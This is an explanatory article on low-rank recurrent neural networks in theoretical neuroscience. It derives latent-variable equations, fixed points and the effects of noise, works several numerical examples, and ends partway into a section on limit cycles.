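# Low-rank recurrent networks: reducing trained network dynamics to a few interpretable variables

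## Recurrent networks, rank and the test tasks

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a network of simple units whose activity at each moment depends on the network's inputs and its previous activity. This feedback lets the network hold information over time, so RNNs suit tasks such as keeping a value in memory, averaging a noisy signal or producing a rhythm. Neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits by training a network on a task that an animal also performs, then comparing the network's units with recorded neurons.

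A low-rank recurrent network is an RNN whose table of connection strengths is a sum of a few terms, each built from two lists of numbers with one entry per unit. An ordinary RNN instead has a separate free number for every pair of units. Under the low-rank restriction, a handful of variables can describe the activity of thousands of units, and theorists can write down the equations for those variables and often solve them. Most research on these networks comes from theoretical neuroscience.

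### The rate equation

The standard model gives each of the N units one number that changes continuously in time:

$$\tau\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j) + \sum_{s} I^{(s)}_i u_s(t), \qquad z(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of unit i, which stands for the total current flowing into a neuron. The function φ turns activation into a firing rate. It is usually tanh, which has slope 1 at zero and flattens out at −1 and +1. Neurons do not fire at negative rates, so these rates make most sense as departures from a baseline. $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, and these strengths form the N by N connection matrix J. The leak term $-x_i$ makes a unit with no input lose about 63% of its activation in each time constant τ. The signals $u_s(t)$ come from outside the network, and the input vector $I^{(s)}$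 sets how strongly signal s drives each unit. The output z is a sum of the firing rates, weighted by the readout vector w.

Papers place factors of N differently. For example, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, divide the readout by √N, while Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, leave the factor out. The choice rescales the vectors but doesn't change what the equation can do.

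Training usually starts from random connections with mean zero and variance $g^2/N$, where g sets their strength. The researcher then uses gradient descent: run the network on example trials, measure the squared difference between z and the correct output, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error. Schuessler and colleagues did this with 256 units, so J had 65,536 entries.

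### Flow fields, fixed points and attractors

At any instant the N activations are the coordinates of a point in an N-dimensional state space, and the point moves as activity changes. The flow field gives its speed and direction at every location. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, introduce the idea with a frictionless pendulum, whose state is its position and velocity. An arrow at each point of the plane shows how the state changes next, and following the arrows from any start gives the whole future motion. A push bends the path for as long as it lasts. In a network, a constant input changes the flow field itself for its duration, so a cue can switch the network's behaviour.

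One dimension is enough for several of the basic terms. Take a single unit that excites itself with strength a, and measure time in units of τ:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + a\tanh(x)$$

A fixed point is a state where the speed is zero. For a below 1, the only fixed point is x = 0, and it is stable because a small displacement dies away. For a = 2 there are three, at 0 and at about ±1.92. The outer two are stable and are called attractors. Zero is unstable, since a displacement of 0.1 grows until x reaches 1.92. This single unit can therefore store one bit as the sign of x. An input pulse flips the sign if it is strong enough to carry x across zero, and otherwise has no lasting effect.

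If tanh is replaced with a straight line of slope 1 and a is set to 1, the self-excitation cancels the leak, and without input every value of x is a fixed point. These fixed points form a line attractor, a type of continuous attractor. With an input, the equation becomes dx/dt = u(t), so x adds up all past input. The cancellation has to be precise. At a = 0.99 the stored value decays with a time constant of 100τ, and at a = 1.01 it grows at the same rate.

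For two dimensions, Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, use the system

$$\dot x_1 = (1-x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1/2 - x_2$$

which has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a third fixed point at the origin. Very close to a fixed point the flow is approximately linear, and a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, describes it. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the growth rates along its special directions; a negative rate means decay. At the origin the rates are about 0.37 and −1.37. States therefore approach along one direction and leave along the other, and such a point is a saddle. It sits on the boundary between the regions that drain into the two attractors, so a tiny difference near it decides where the state ends up. For the rate equation, with τ = 1, the Jacobian has entries $-\delta_{ij} + J_{ij}\,\phi'(x_j)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.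 The slope $\phi'(x_j)$ is the gain of unit j. A unit pushed onto the flat part of tanh has a gain near zero and passes on almost no change.

Two dimensions also allow a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby states converge to. (On a line this is impossible, because a returning state would have to move left through a point where the flow had already sent it right.) Describe the state by its distance r from the origin and its angle θ, and let

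$$\dot r = r(1-r^2), \qquad \dot\theta = \omega$$

From any starting point except the origin, the state converges to the circle r = 1. If ω is not zero, the state goes round the circle forever with period 2π/ω. The pendulum's motion also repeats, but the size of its swing depends on how it started, so its loops are not limit cycles. If ω is zero, every point on the circle is a fixed point, and the state stays at the one it reaches. The system is then a ring attractor, which can store an angle.

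Trained networks only approximate these ideal objects. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to report the average of the last two input pulses, which requires remembering two graded values. A perfect solution would be a plane of fixed points. They found only two true fixed points and a curved sheet of slow points, where the state drifts negligibly during a trial of about 30 seconds.

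### Rank and singular values

The outer product of two vectors m and n is the matrix with entries $m_i n_j$. For m = (2, 1, 2) and n = (1, 2, 2),

$$m n^T = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 & 4\\ 1 & 2 & 2\\ 2 & 4 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

Every column is a multiple of m and every row a multiple of n, so the matrix has only one independent direction and its rank is one. Multiplying it by a vector r gives m times the scalar product n·r. For r = (1, 0, 1), the scalar product is 3 and the result is (6, 3, 6). For any r, the result is a multiple of m and depends on r only through the single number n·r.

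Rank is harder to spot in a matrix such as

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 & 2\\ 2 & 2 & 0\\ 0 & 2 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

Its third row equals twice the first minus twice the second, so only two rows are independent and the rank is two. The singular value decomposition finds this structure in any matrix. It writes the matrix as a sum of outer products of unit-length vectors, perpendicular to one another on each side, with a non-negative weight on each term:

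$$M = 6\cdot\tfrac13\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}\tfrac13\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\end{pmatrix} \;+\; 3\cdot\tfrac13\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\-2\end{pmatrix}\tfrac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are the singular values, here 6, 3 and 0, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Truncation keeps the largest and discards the rest. Keeping only the term with weight 6 gives the rank-one matrix closest to M in summed squared error. The squared entries of this matrix sum to 36, compared with 45 for M. A matrix of independent random numbers has N nonzero singular values, so it is full-rank, and there is no gap between a few large singular values and the others.

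In a network of 1,000 units, the connectivity matrix J has a million entries, while a rank-two J needs only 4,000 numbers. But a network with a truncated J may behave differently from the original even when the two matrices are close. Activity passes through the connections repeatedly, so a small error in J can move or remove a fixed point.

### The tasks

Researchers have tested low-rank methods mostly on a small set of tasks, many of them simplified from experiments on monkeys.

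| Task | Inputs | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop memory | Two or three channels, each at zero except for brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random times | One output per channel, holding the sign of that channel's latest pulse |
| Evidence integration | One noisy signal with a positive or negative mean | The sign of the mean |
| Context-dependent decision-making | Two noisy signals and two context cues, one of which is on | The sign of the mean of the cued signal |
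| Delayed comparison | Two pulses of different size, separated by a delay | Which pulse was larger |
| Delayed match-to-sample | Two stimuli, each of type A or B, separated by a delay | One response if they match, another if they differ |
| K-back | A random number of pulses, each +1 or −1 | The value of the K-th most recent pulse |

The standard flip-flop task needs one stable state for every combination of stored signs, so three channels need eight. Schuessler and colleagues describe the standard two-channel version, but in their simulations the correct output was nonzero only on the channel that had just received a pulse. This also takes four stable states, but in a different arrangement, so their flip-flop results are not strictly comparable with those from the standard version.

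Evidence integration requires something close to a line attractor, at least for the length of a trial. In *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* (2023), the signal is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk that is continually pulled towards its mean, so its value at one moment is a poor guide to the sign of that mean. Context-dependent decision-making is harder because the network must also use a cue to select between two signals, both present on every trial. The task follows an experiment by Mante and colleagues in which monkeys watched moving coloured dots and reported either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. A linear network cannot do this because the cue only adds its own contribution to the output and cannot change the weight on either signal, so the network has to use the nonlinearity of φ.

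Delayed comparison and delayed match-to-sample have the same trial structure, which Valente, Dubreuil and Ostojic lay out as fixation, first stimulus, delay, second stimulus and decision. In the comparison task, the network must store a graded quantity. Schuessler and colleagues drew pulse sizes between 0.5 and 1.5, at least 0.2 apart, with a random delay between the pulses. In match-to-sample, the network must store only a category, A or B, but the correct decision about the second stimulus depends on the first, since B is a match after B but not after A.

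K-back is the most demanding task on the list. With K = 2 and the pulses +1, +1, −1, +1, the correct answer is −1. The number of pulses varies, so the network has to hold the last K signs at all times and shift them along whenever a new pulse arrives. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic added this task because context-dependent decision-making and match-to-sample are "particularly prone to low-dimensional implementations". The same caution applies to the whole set, since most of these tasks have only a few channels and require very little memory.

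### Networks that researchers can simulate but not explain

A researcher can know every weight of a trained network and compute its response to any input without knowing why those weights solve the task, even when the task is this small. Sussillo and Barak called such networks black boxes and looked for an explanation in the flow field. They trained a network of 1,000 units on the three-channel flip-flop, then searched numerically for fixed points, starting from 600 states that the network had passed through. They found 26. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To test what the saddles did, they gave the network input pulses of increasing size. The state passed closer and closer to a saddle, until a large enough pulse moved it to the next memory.

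This explains how the network switches in terms of its flow field, but not which features of the million connections produce the eight attractors or how changing some connections would affect those attractors. Later work has not answered these questions in general. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) still describes a full understanding of RNN dynamics and mechanisms as an open problem.

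The low-rank programme began when *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2017) pointed out that several older methods for designing or training recurrent networks all arrive at low-rank structure. Different groups had developed these methods independently and for different purposes. The simplest case is the Hopfield network of 1982, a model of associative memory. It stores a pattern ξ of +1s and −1s by adding the outer product of ξ with itself to J, so each stored pattern contributes one rank-one term.

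Echo-state networks and FORCE learning reach the same structure by another route. Both start from fixed random connections, train only the readout weights, and feed the output back into the network. If the output z returns to unit i with strength $f_i$, that unit receives

$$f_i\, z = \sum_{j} \frac{f_i w_j}{N}\,\phi(x_j)$$

Feeding an output back into the network gives each unit the same input as an extra connection matrix with entries $f_i w_j/N$, which is an outer product. Each output that feeds back adds one rank-one term to the random matrix. Sussillo and Barak trained their flip-flop network with FORCE, and its three outputs amount to a rank-three change. The Neural Engineering Framework, a method for building networks that carry out a chosen computation, uses the same type of feedback loop. In predictive spiking networks, whose units emit discrete spikes as neurons do, requiring the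 population to represent information efficiently leads to a similar matrix.

The agreement is only suggestive, because these methods find low-rank structure partly because their designers built in a bottleneck. Hopfield's rule adds one term per pattern, and a feedback loop through three outputs can produce at most three terms. Whether training without any bottleneck also produces low-rank structure is a separate empirical question.

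Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic turned the shared form into a class of models of its own. They wrote the connection matrix as

$$J_{ij} = g\,\chi_{ij} + P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R} m^{(r)}_i n^{(r)}_j$$

where χ is a matrix of independent random numbers with variance 1/N and P has a rank R far below N. The random part stands for all the connectivity that the theory leaves unspecified. The vectors m and n in P are known and fixed, and the theory sets out to predict the network's activity from their geometry.

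## How low-rank connectivity reduces to a few equations

The prediction is simplest without the random part, when g = 0 and J is only the sum of R outer products. Ordinary algebra then reduces the N equations for the units to R equations for the latent variables.

### The derivation

With this J, the recurrent input to unit i is

$$\sum_{j} J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} m^{(r)}_i \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} n^{(r)}_j\,\phi(x_j)\right]$$

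The index i does not appear in the bracket, so the bracket has the same value for every unit. It is the overlap of $n^{(r)}$ with the firing rates. Call it $\kappa^{rec}_r$. The rate equation for all units together is then

$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \sum_{r}\kappa^{rec}_r\, m^{(r)} + \sum_s u_s(t)\, I^{(s)}$$

Apart from the leak, every term on the right points along one of the m vectors or one of the input vectors. Split x into a part inside the space that these vectors span and a remainder $x_\perp$ perpendicular to all of them. Only the leak acts on the remainder:

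$$\tau\frac{dx_\perp}{dt} = -x_\perp \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_\perp(t) = e^{-t/\tau}\,x_\perp(0)$$

After five time constants less than 1% of it is left. Activity that starts inside the space never leaves it.

Inside the space, the activation of each unit has the form

$$x_i = \sum_r \kappa_r\, m^{(r)}_i + \sum_s v_s\, I^{(s)}_i$$

where the latent variable $\kappa_r$ is the coordinate of the activity along $m^{(r)}$, and $v_s$ is the coordinate along the input vector $I^{(s)}$. Put this into both sides of the rate equation and match the coefficients of each vector, which works as long as no vector is a combination of the others. The result is

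$$\tau\frac{d\kappa_r}{dt} = -\kappa_r + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n^{(r)}_i\,\phi\Big(\sum_l \kappa_l\, m^{(l)}_i + \sum_s v_s\, I^{(s)}_i\Big), \qquad \tau\frac{dv_s}{dt} = -v_s + u_s(t)$$

Each $v_s$ is a smoothed copy of its input signal and does not depend on the network, so a researcher can compute it in advance. Only the remaining R equations interact, so the flow field of a rank-two network of 1,000 units can be plotted in two dimensions.

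Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, present the reduction in this form and note that it holds for any finite network, whatever the entries of the vectors. It requires no averaging or limit of many units. But it reduces only the number of variables. The sum on the right still runs over all N units, and the flow field still depends on every entry of m, n and I. Simplifying the sum requires a further assumption, usually that the entries come from a Gaussian distribution.

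The choice of vectors is partly a matter of convention. Doubling m and halving n leaves J unchanged but halves κ, and at rank two or more the m vectors can also be mixed if the n vectors change to compensate. Beiran and colleagues fix the choice by taking the vectors from the singular value decomposition. The numerical value of a latent variable therefore means little on its own, but the number of fixed points, their stability and the decay rates do not depend on the convention.

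### Two definitions of κ

The definition of κ also varies between papers. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) uses the coordinate along m, as this section does. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic instead define κ as the overlap of n with the firing rates, averaged over the random part of the connections, and *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) also uses the product of n with the rates. In the notation above, their quantity is $\kappa^{rec}$.

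The coordinate $\kappa$ follows the overlap $\kappa^{rec}$ according to $\tau\, d\kappa/dt = -\kappa + \kappa^{rec}$. The two are equal at a fixed point, but otherwise $\kappa$ lags behind $\kappa^{rec}$ with time constant $\tau$. This difference matters when comparing trajectories plotted in different papers, but not when comparing fixed points.

Some models put the leak on the firing rates instead, with $\tau\,dr/dt = -r + \phi(Jr + \dots)$. There the overlap of n with r obeys the same equation as the coordinate does here, except that the input signals enter it directly, without the smoothing.

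### A one-bit memory by hand

Let m have entries of +1 or −1 in any arrangement, let n = 2m, and let φ be tanh. The overlap of m and n is 2. With no input, $x_i = \kappa m_i$. Since tanh is an odd function, $\tanh(\kappa m_i) = m_i \tanh\kappa$, and since $m_i^2 = 1$, the sum over units is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i 2m_i \cdot m_i\tanh\kappa = 2\tanh\kappa \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + 2\tanh\kappa$$

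This is the equation of the single unit that excites itself with strength 2, so the N units together behave like that unit, with stable points at about ±1.915. The slope of the right-hand side, $-1 + 2/\cosh^2\kappa$, gives the growth rate of a small disturbance in units of 1/τ. It is +1 at zero and about −0.83 at the stable points, where a disturbance fades a little more slowly than in an unconnected unit.

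We can check this with four units and m = (1, −1, −1, 1). Connections are then +0.5 between units of the same sign and −0.5 between units of opposite sign. At κ = 1 the firing rates are ±0.762, so unit 1 receives 4 × 0.5 × 0.762 = 1.523. After subtracting the leak of 1, its activity grows at 0.523 per time constant. The reduced equation gives the same rate, −1 + 2 tanh(1) = 0.523.

Near κ = 0, tanh is almost a straight line of slope 1, so the growth rate of κ is the overlap of m and n minus one, whatever the individual entries are. At higher rank, the R by R matrix of overlaps between the n vectors and the m vectors plays this role. Beiran and colleagues use the fact that its eigenvalues are the nonzero eigenvalues of J, so this small matrix determines whether a large network's resting state is stable. Further from zero, the individual entries matter. For example, if half the units have entries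 of $\pm\sqrt2$ in m, the other half have zeros, and n = 2m as before, the overlap is still 2, but the two stable states are now at about ±1.354.

Now add an input along m. Because I = m, the two coordinates merge into one, and the equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + 2\tanh\kappa + u(t)$$

Suppose the network is in the negative stable state, κ ≈ −1.915. Without input, the speed between −1.915 and 0 is negative, with a minimum of about −0.53 at κ ≈ −0.88. A constant input u raises the speed at every κ. When u exceeds about 0.53, the speed is positive everywhere on the negative side, because the stable state there and the unstable point have merged and disappeared. The state then moves to the positive side. Once it passes zero, the input can stop and κ will continue to +1.915.

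A pulse must therefore be strong enough and long enough to flip the bit. A pulse of strength 1 has to last about 3 time constants. At strength 0.6 it has to last about 12, because the state moves slowly past −0.88. Below 0.53 no duration is enough, so weak distracting inputs do not accumulate. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found the same behaviour in networks that also have a random part. In these networks, an input along n increases the activity along m, and a strong one removes one of the two stable states.

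An input can also affect the memory without pushing κ in either direction. Let I have entries of ±1 that agree in sign with m on exactly half the units, so that its overlap with both m and n is zero. For a constant input of strength v, once the activity along I has settled,

$$\tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \tanh(\kappa+v) + \tanh(\kappa-v)$$

The dynamics are symmetric in the sign of κ, so this input cannot select which value the network stores. But it drives the units onto the flat parts of tanh, where their gain is low. When v exceeds about 0.97, zero becomes the only fixed point, so the network loses the stored bit.

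### The linear network and its four overlaps

If φ is the identity, the gain is always 1 and an input perpendicular to n has no effect on κ. The sum over units then splits into separate scalar products. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, work through the case of rank one with one input and one output. Write $\sigma_{ab}$ for the overlap of vectors a and b. With τ = 1,

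$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -v + u(t), \qquad \frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -(1-\sigma_{nm})\,\kappa + \sigma_{nI}\,v, \qquad z = \sigma_{wm}\,\kappa + \sigma_{wI}\,v$$

Only four numbers from the four vectors appear. The overlap $\sigma_{nI}$ sets how much of the input enters the feedback loop, and $\sigma_{nm}$ sets how strongly the loop sustains itself. The remaining two are the weights with which the output reads the loop and the input. A single brief pulse at time zero produces the output

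$$z(t) = \Big(\sigma_{wI} - \frac{\sigma_{wm}\sigma_{nI}}{\sigma_{nm}}\Big)e^{-t} + \frac{\sigma_{wm}\sigma_{nI}}{\sigma_{nm}}\,e^{-(1-\sigma_{nm})t}$$

The first exponential is the ordinary leak of the units. The second is the memory that the connections add, with a time constant of $1/(1-\sigma_{nm})$ in units of τ, or five times τ when $\sigma_{nm}$ is 0.8. When $\sigma_{nm}$ is exactly 1, the network is a line attractor, like the single linear unit. A linear network never has two separate stable states, so it cannot store a bit as the tanh network does.

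Ger and Barak trained a network of 500 units to respond to a pulse with the output $e^{-0.2t}$. According to the formula, $\sigma_{nm}$ must be 0.8, $\sigma_{wI}$ must be 1, which removes the $e^{-t}$ term, and the product $\sigma_{wm}\sigma_{nI}$ must be 0.8. The four vectors contain 2,000 numbers, which have to meet only these three conditions. The conditions don't determine all four overlaps, because a network that picks up twice as much input and reads it out half as strongly produces the same output.

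In the same paper, two networks with identical values of these four overlaps but different values of other quantities, such as the length of m, produced identical outputs, even when the input was noisy. So no experiment that only presents inputs and records the output can tell these two networks apart. They diverged when trained further, because the equations for learning contain overlaps that the equations for activity do not.

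The number of overlaps grows with the rank and the number of inputs and outputs. Each readout vector and each n vector has an overlap with each input vector and each m vector, so a rank-two network with one input and one output has nine.

### Starting states outside the space

In the derivation above, the part of the starting state outside the space fades, but while it fades it still passes through φ and can alter κ. In the one-bit memory, for example, the reduced equation takes a starting value of κ = 0.1 to +1.915. Suppose we add $3m_i$ to the activation of a quarter of the units and subtract $m_i$ from the rest. This pattern is perpendicular to m, so κ is still 0.1. But tanh compresses the few large values more than the many small ones, so the overlap of n with the firing rates drops from +0.20 to −0.58. κ crosses zero within about a fifth of a time constant, and the network ends in the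 negative state. A flow field in κ alone therefore gives the wrong final state here, although it describes the dynamics correctly once the remainder has faded.

The exact solution for a linear network shows the effect more simply. For rank one, with τ = 1 and no input,

$$x(t) = e^{-t}\Big[x(0) + \sigma_{n0}\,\frac{e^{\sigma_{nm}t}-1}{\sigma_{nm}}\;m\Big]$$

where $\sigma_{n0}$ is the overlap of n with the starting state. The trajectory lies in the plane of m and x(0), and the connections act on the starting state only through its overlap with n. When $\sigma_{nm}$ is zero the fraction becomes t. The term along m then grows from nothing, peaks after one time constant and decays, so the total activity can rise before it falls even though the network is stable.

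Bondanelli, Deneux and colleagues (2021), in *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, applied a higher-rank version of this solution to recordings of 2,343 neurons in awake mice. When a sound stops, activity in the auditory cortex often rises again before returning to baseline. In their linear model, the sound affects this later activity only by setting its starting state. One connection matrix for all 16 sounds explained about 52% of the variance in the responses, against 10% for a model in which each neuron has a fixed response shape that sounds can only scale. The starting states also overlapped with the fitted n vectors more than random patterns did, as the formula requires for a strong response. This overlap is weaker evidence, because the n vectors were fitted to the same responses.

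### Noise

Noise keeps pushing activity out of the space that the m vectors span, so its effect does not fade as that of a starting state does. Whether the reduction still holds depends on how the noise enters. Pals and colleagues obtain an exact set of R noisy equations when activity starts in this space and noise enters only along the m vectors. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, impose a similar condition when they build networks that follow a chosen noisy flow field. Many units share this type of noise, whereas modellers more often give each unit independent noise. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose shared noise to keep the algebra tractable, not because measurements support it.

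Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, worked out both cases for linear networks. They split the activity into a local part, which is each unit's smoothed noise, and a recurrent part, which arrives through the connections. In a rank-one network, the recurrent part always points along m, while the local part can point in any direction the noise does.

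If all units receive one shared noise signal through an input vector I, activity stays in the plane of m and I, as it does for a smooth input. The connections contribute only if I overlaps with n, but their effect can be large. One example is a pair of units, one excitatory and one inhibitory, in which both units receive w times the excitatory activity minus wg times the inhibitory activity. The matrix has rank one, with m along (1, 1) and n along (1, −g). Without connections, the total variance of the two units would be 0.5. With w = 5 and g = 1.1, the connections reduce this to 0.33 when the noise pushes both units the same way, and raise it to about 15.2 when noise of the same strength pushes them in opposite directions, because that noise lies almost exactly along n.

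Private noise, independent for each unit, gives activity in all N dimensions. For $J = k\,m n^T$, with m and n of length 1, the covariance matrix of the activity is

$$\Sigma = \frac12\left\{\mathbb{1} + \frac{k}{2-\lambda}\left[n m^T + m n^T + \frac{k}{1-\lambda}\,m m^T\right]\right\}, \qquad \lambda = k\; m\cdot n$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is the identity matrix, and λ is the nonzero eigenvalue of J, which must be below 1 for the activity to be stable. In N − 2 directions the variance is ½, as it would be if the units had no connections. In the plane of m and n, the variance is above ½ in one direction and below ½ in another. For k = 2, these variances are 4.61 and 0.39 when λ = 0.6, with the high-variance direction mostly along m, and 0.79 and 0.21 when λ = −1. As λ approaches 1, the larger variance grows without limit because the network integrates its own noise along m.

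The vector n appears in this matrix because unit j receives unit i's noise through the connection $k\,m_j n_i$. That noise is also part of unit i's own activity, so the two units vary together in proportion to $m_j n_i$. Connections of rank R shape the variance along up to 2R directions, R from the m vectors and R from the n vectors. Valente, Ostojic and Pillow (2021), in *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network*, had shown that for linear networks that update in discrete steps, R latent variables are enough to describe the activity without noise, but an equivalent model may need as many as 2R with noise, depending on how much the spaces of the m and n vectors overlap.

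This has a practical use for brain recordings. When a few shared signals drive a network, m can be inferred from the covariance of its activity but n cannot, so Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues suggest that private noise could make n easier to infer. Their derivation assumes a linear network.

In a nonlinear network, private noise also changes the flow field of κ. If each activation in a one-bit memory with very many units fluctuates independently with standard deviation s, the fluctuations nearly cancel in κ, where their size is s/√N. But they still push each unit onto the flat part of tanh some of the time, which lowers its average gain and pulls the two stable states towards zero. When s is above about 1.34, the average gain at κ = 0 is below one half, so the overlap of 2 can no longer make up for the leak and the network can't hold the bit.

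The random part of J, which the derivation has left out so far, has a similar effect even when the activity is constant. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found that it adds a different, irregular input to each unit, which lowers the average gain and shrinks κ. In a simulated network of 3,500 units that received a step input, the two main directions of activity still lay in the plane of m and I, but the activity outside that plane grew quickly with g.

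## Flow fields when all neurons share one distribution

If the network is very large and the entries of the connectivity vectors are drawn at random from one Gaussian distribution, the sum over all N units in the equation for the latent variables becomes a product of the units' average gain and the matrix of overlaps between the n vectors and the m vectors. The eigenvalues of this small matrix determine whether the network falls silent, stores one bit, oscillates or stores an angle.

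### From a sum over units to an average gain

In a rank-R network, each unit has 2R connectivity values, one from each m vector and one from each n vector. Here, each unit's values are an independent sample from the same zero-mean Gaussian distribution. The values of a single unit may be correlated, and the network uses these correlations to compute. We can assume that the entries of each m vector have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with those of the other m vectors, because mixing the m vectors, and changing the n vectors to compensate, always achieves this.

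Without input, the activation of a unit is $h = \sum_l \kappa_l m^{(l)}$. This is a sum of Gaussian variables, so across the population h is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

$$\Delta = \kappa_1^2 + \dots + \kappa_R^2$$

which is the squared distance of the latent state from the origin. The sum in the equation for $\kappa_r$ is the average of $n^{(r)}\phi(h)$ over the units. As N grows, this average approaches the expected value $E[n^{(r)}\phi(h)]$.

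To evaluate it, split $n^{(r)}$ into a multiple of h and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with h:

$$n^{(r)} = \frac{c}{\Delta}\,h + e, \qquad c = E[n^{(r)} h]$$

For Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent, so e contributes $E[e]\,E[\phi(h)] = 0$. What remains is $(c/\Delta)\,E[h\,\phi(h)]$. The Gaussian density p satisfies $h\,p(h) = -\Delta\,p'(h)$, and integrating by parts gives $E[h\,\phi(h)] = \Delta\,E[\phi'(h)]$. The two factors of Δ cancel:

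$$E[n^{(r)}\phi(h)] = c\;E[\phi'(h)]$$

This identity is called Stein's lemma. It turns the average of a product into a covariance times the average gain. The covariance c is $\sum_s S_{rs}\kappa_s$, where $S_{rs}$ is the overlap of $n^{(r)}$ with $m^{(s)}$. Writing κ for the list of all R latent variables, Beiran and colleagues obtain

$$\tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + G(\Delta)\,S\,\kappa, \qquad G(\Delta) = E\big[\phi'(\sqrt{\Delta}\,z)\big]$$

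where z is a standard Gaussian variable. All the nonlinearity is in the single number G. It equals 1 at the origin and falls as the state moves outwards and more units reach the flat parts of φ.

The remainder e, which can make up most of an n vector, has no effect in the limit of infinite N. In a finite network its average is not exactly zero, which adds an error of order $1/\sqrt N$.

For tanh, G has no simple formula. The function $\phi(x) = \mathrm{erf}(\sqrt\pi\,x/2)$ also has slope 1 at zero and saturates at ±1, and it stays within 0.04 of tanh everywhere. Its slope is $e^{-\pi x^2/4}$, and averaging this over a Gaussian gives

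$$G(\Delta) = \left(1+\frac{\pi\Delta}{2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

The numerical examples below use this function unless they name tanh.

### One latent variable

At rank one, S is a single number λ, the overlap of m and n. A fixed point other than zero requires $\lambda\,G = 1$. Since G is never above 1, this is impossible for λ below 1, and activity decays to zero. For λ above 1 there are two solutions, at

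$$\kappa = \pm\sqrt{\frac{2(\lambda^2-1)}{\pi}}$$

With an overlap of $\lambda = 2$, the two nonzero fixed points are at ±1.38 (±1.34 with tanh). Both are stable, and zero is unstable as before. Near either stable point, a small disturbance decays at a rate of $1-1/\lambda^2$ per time constant, which is 0.75 here.

The one-bit memory with entries of ±1 also had an overlap of 2, but its stable points were further out, at ±1.915. In that network, all units saturated together. With Gaussian entries, the units with large values in m contribute most of the overlap, and they saturate while κ is still small. The leak therefore balances the feedback at a smaller κ.

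### Why a higher rank does not add stable points

At rank R, a fixed point away from the origin must satisfy $S\kappa = \kappa/G$, so κ must be an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue 1/G. Every real eigenvalue above 1 therefore produces a pair of fixed points, one on each side of the origin, at the distance given by the rank-one formula. A rank-ten network can have ten such pairs, but only one pair can be stable.

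The reason is that the average gain is the same number for all latent variables. Write $\kappa(t) = e^{-t/\tau}\,y(t)$, which removes the leak from the equation and leaves

$$\tau\frac{dy}{dt} = G\,S\,y$$

G changes over time, but it multiplies every component of y equally, so we can define a rescaled time s by $ds = G\,dt/\tau$. Then $dy/ds = Sy$, which is linear, and the component of y along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ grows as $e^{\lambda_j s}$. The leak shrinks all components by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their ratios.

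The direction of κ therefore follows the same path as in a linear network, and the nonlinearity only sets how fast it moves along that path. Because φ saturates, κ stays bounded and the gain never reaches zero, so the component with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates. From almost any starting state, κ ends up on the line through the origin along the leading eigenvector, where it obeys the rank-one equation and has at most two stable points. Adding more vectors adds more eigenvalues, but there is still only one leading direction unless the largest eigenvalues tie.

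A rank-two network with eigenvalues 2 and 1.5 has a pair of fixed points at distance 1.38 from the origin along the first eigenvector and another pair at distance 0.89 along the second. At the second pair, the neurons' average gain is 1/1.5, so a small component along the first eigenvector grows at the rate 2/1.5 − 1 = 0.33 per time constant, which makes these points saddles. At the first pair, a small component along the second eigenvector changes at the rate 1.5/2 − 1 = −0.25, so it shrinks. Beiran and colleagues derive the same rates, $\lambda_j/\lambda_i - 1$, by linearising the equation at each fixed point, and show that they hold even when the eigenvectors are not perpendicular.

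This result rules out a single Gaussian population for some of the test tasks. The standard flip-flops need four or eight stable states, which such a population cannot have at any rank. The derivation is for units that all share one distribution centred on zero. With several populations, the gain is not the same in all directions, and the limit of two stable states no longer applies.

### Limit cycles

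The leading eigenvalues can also be a complex pair σ ± iω. The simplest example is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma & -\omega\\ \omega & \sigma\end{pmatrix}$$

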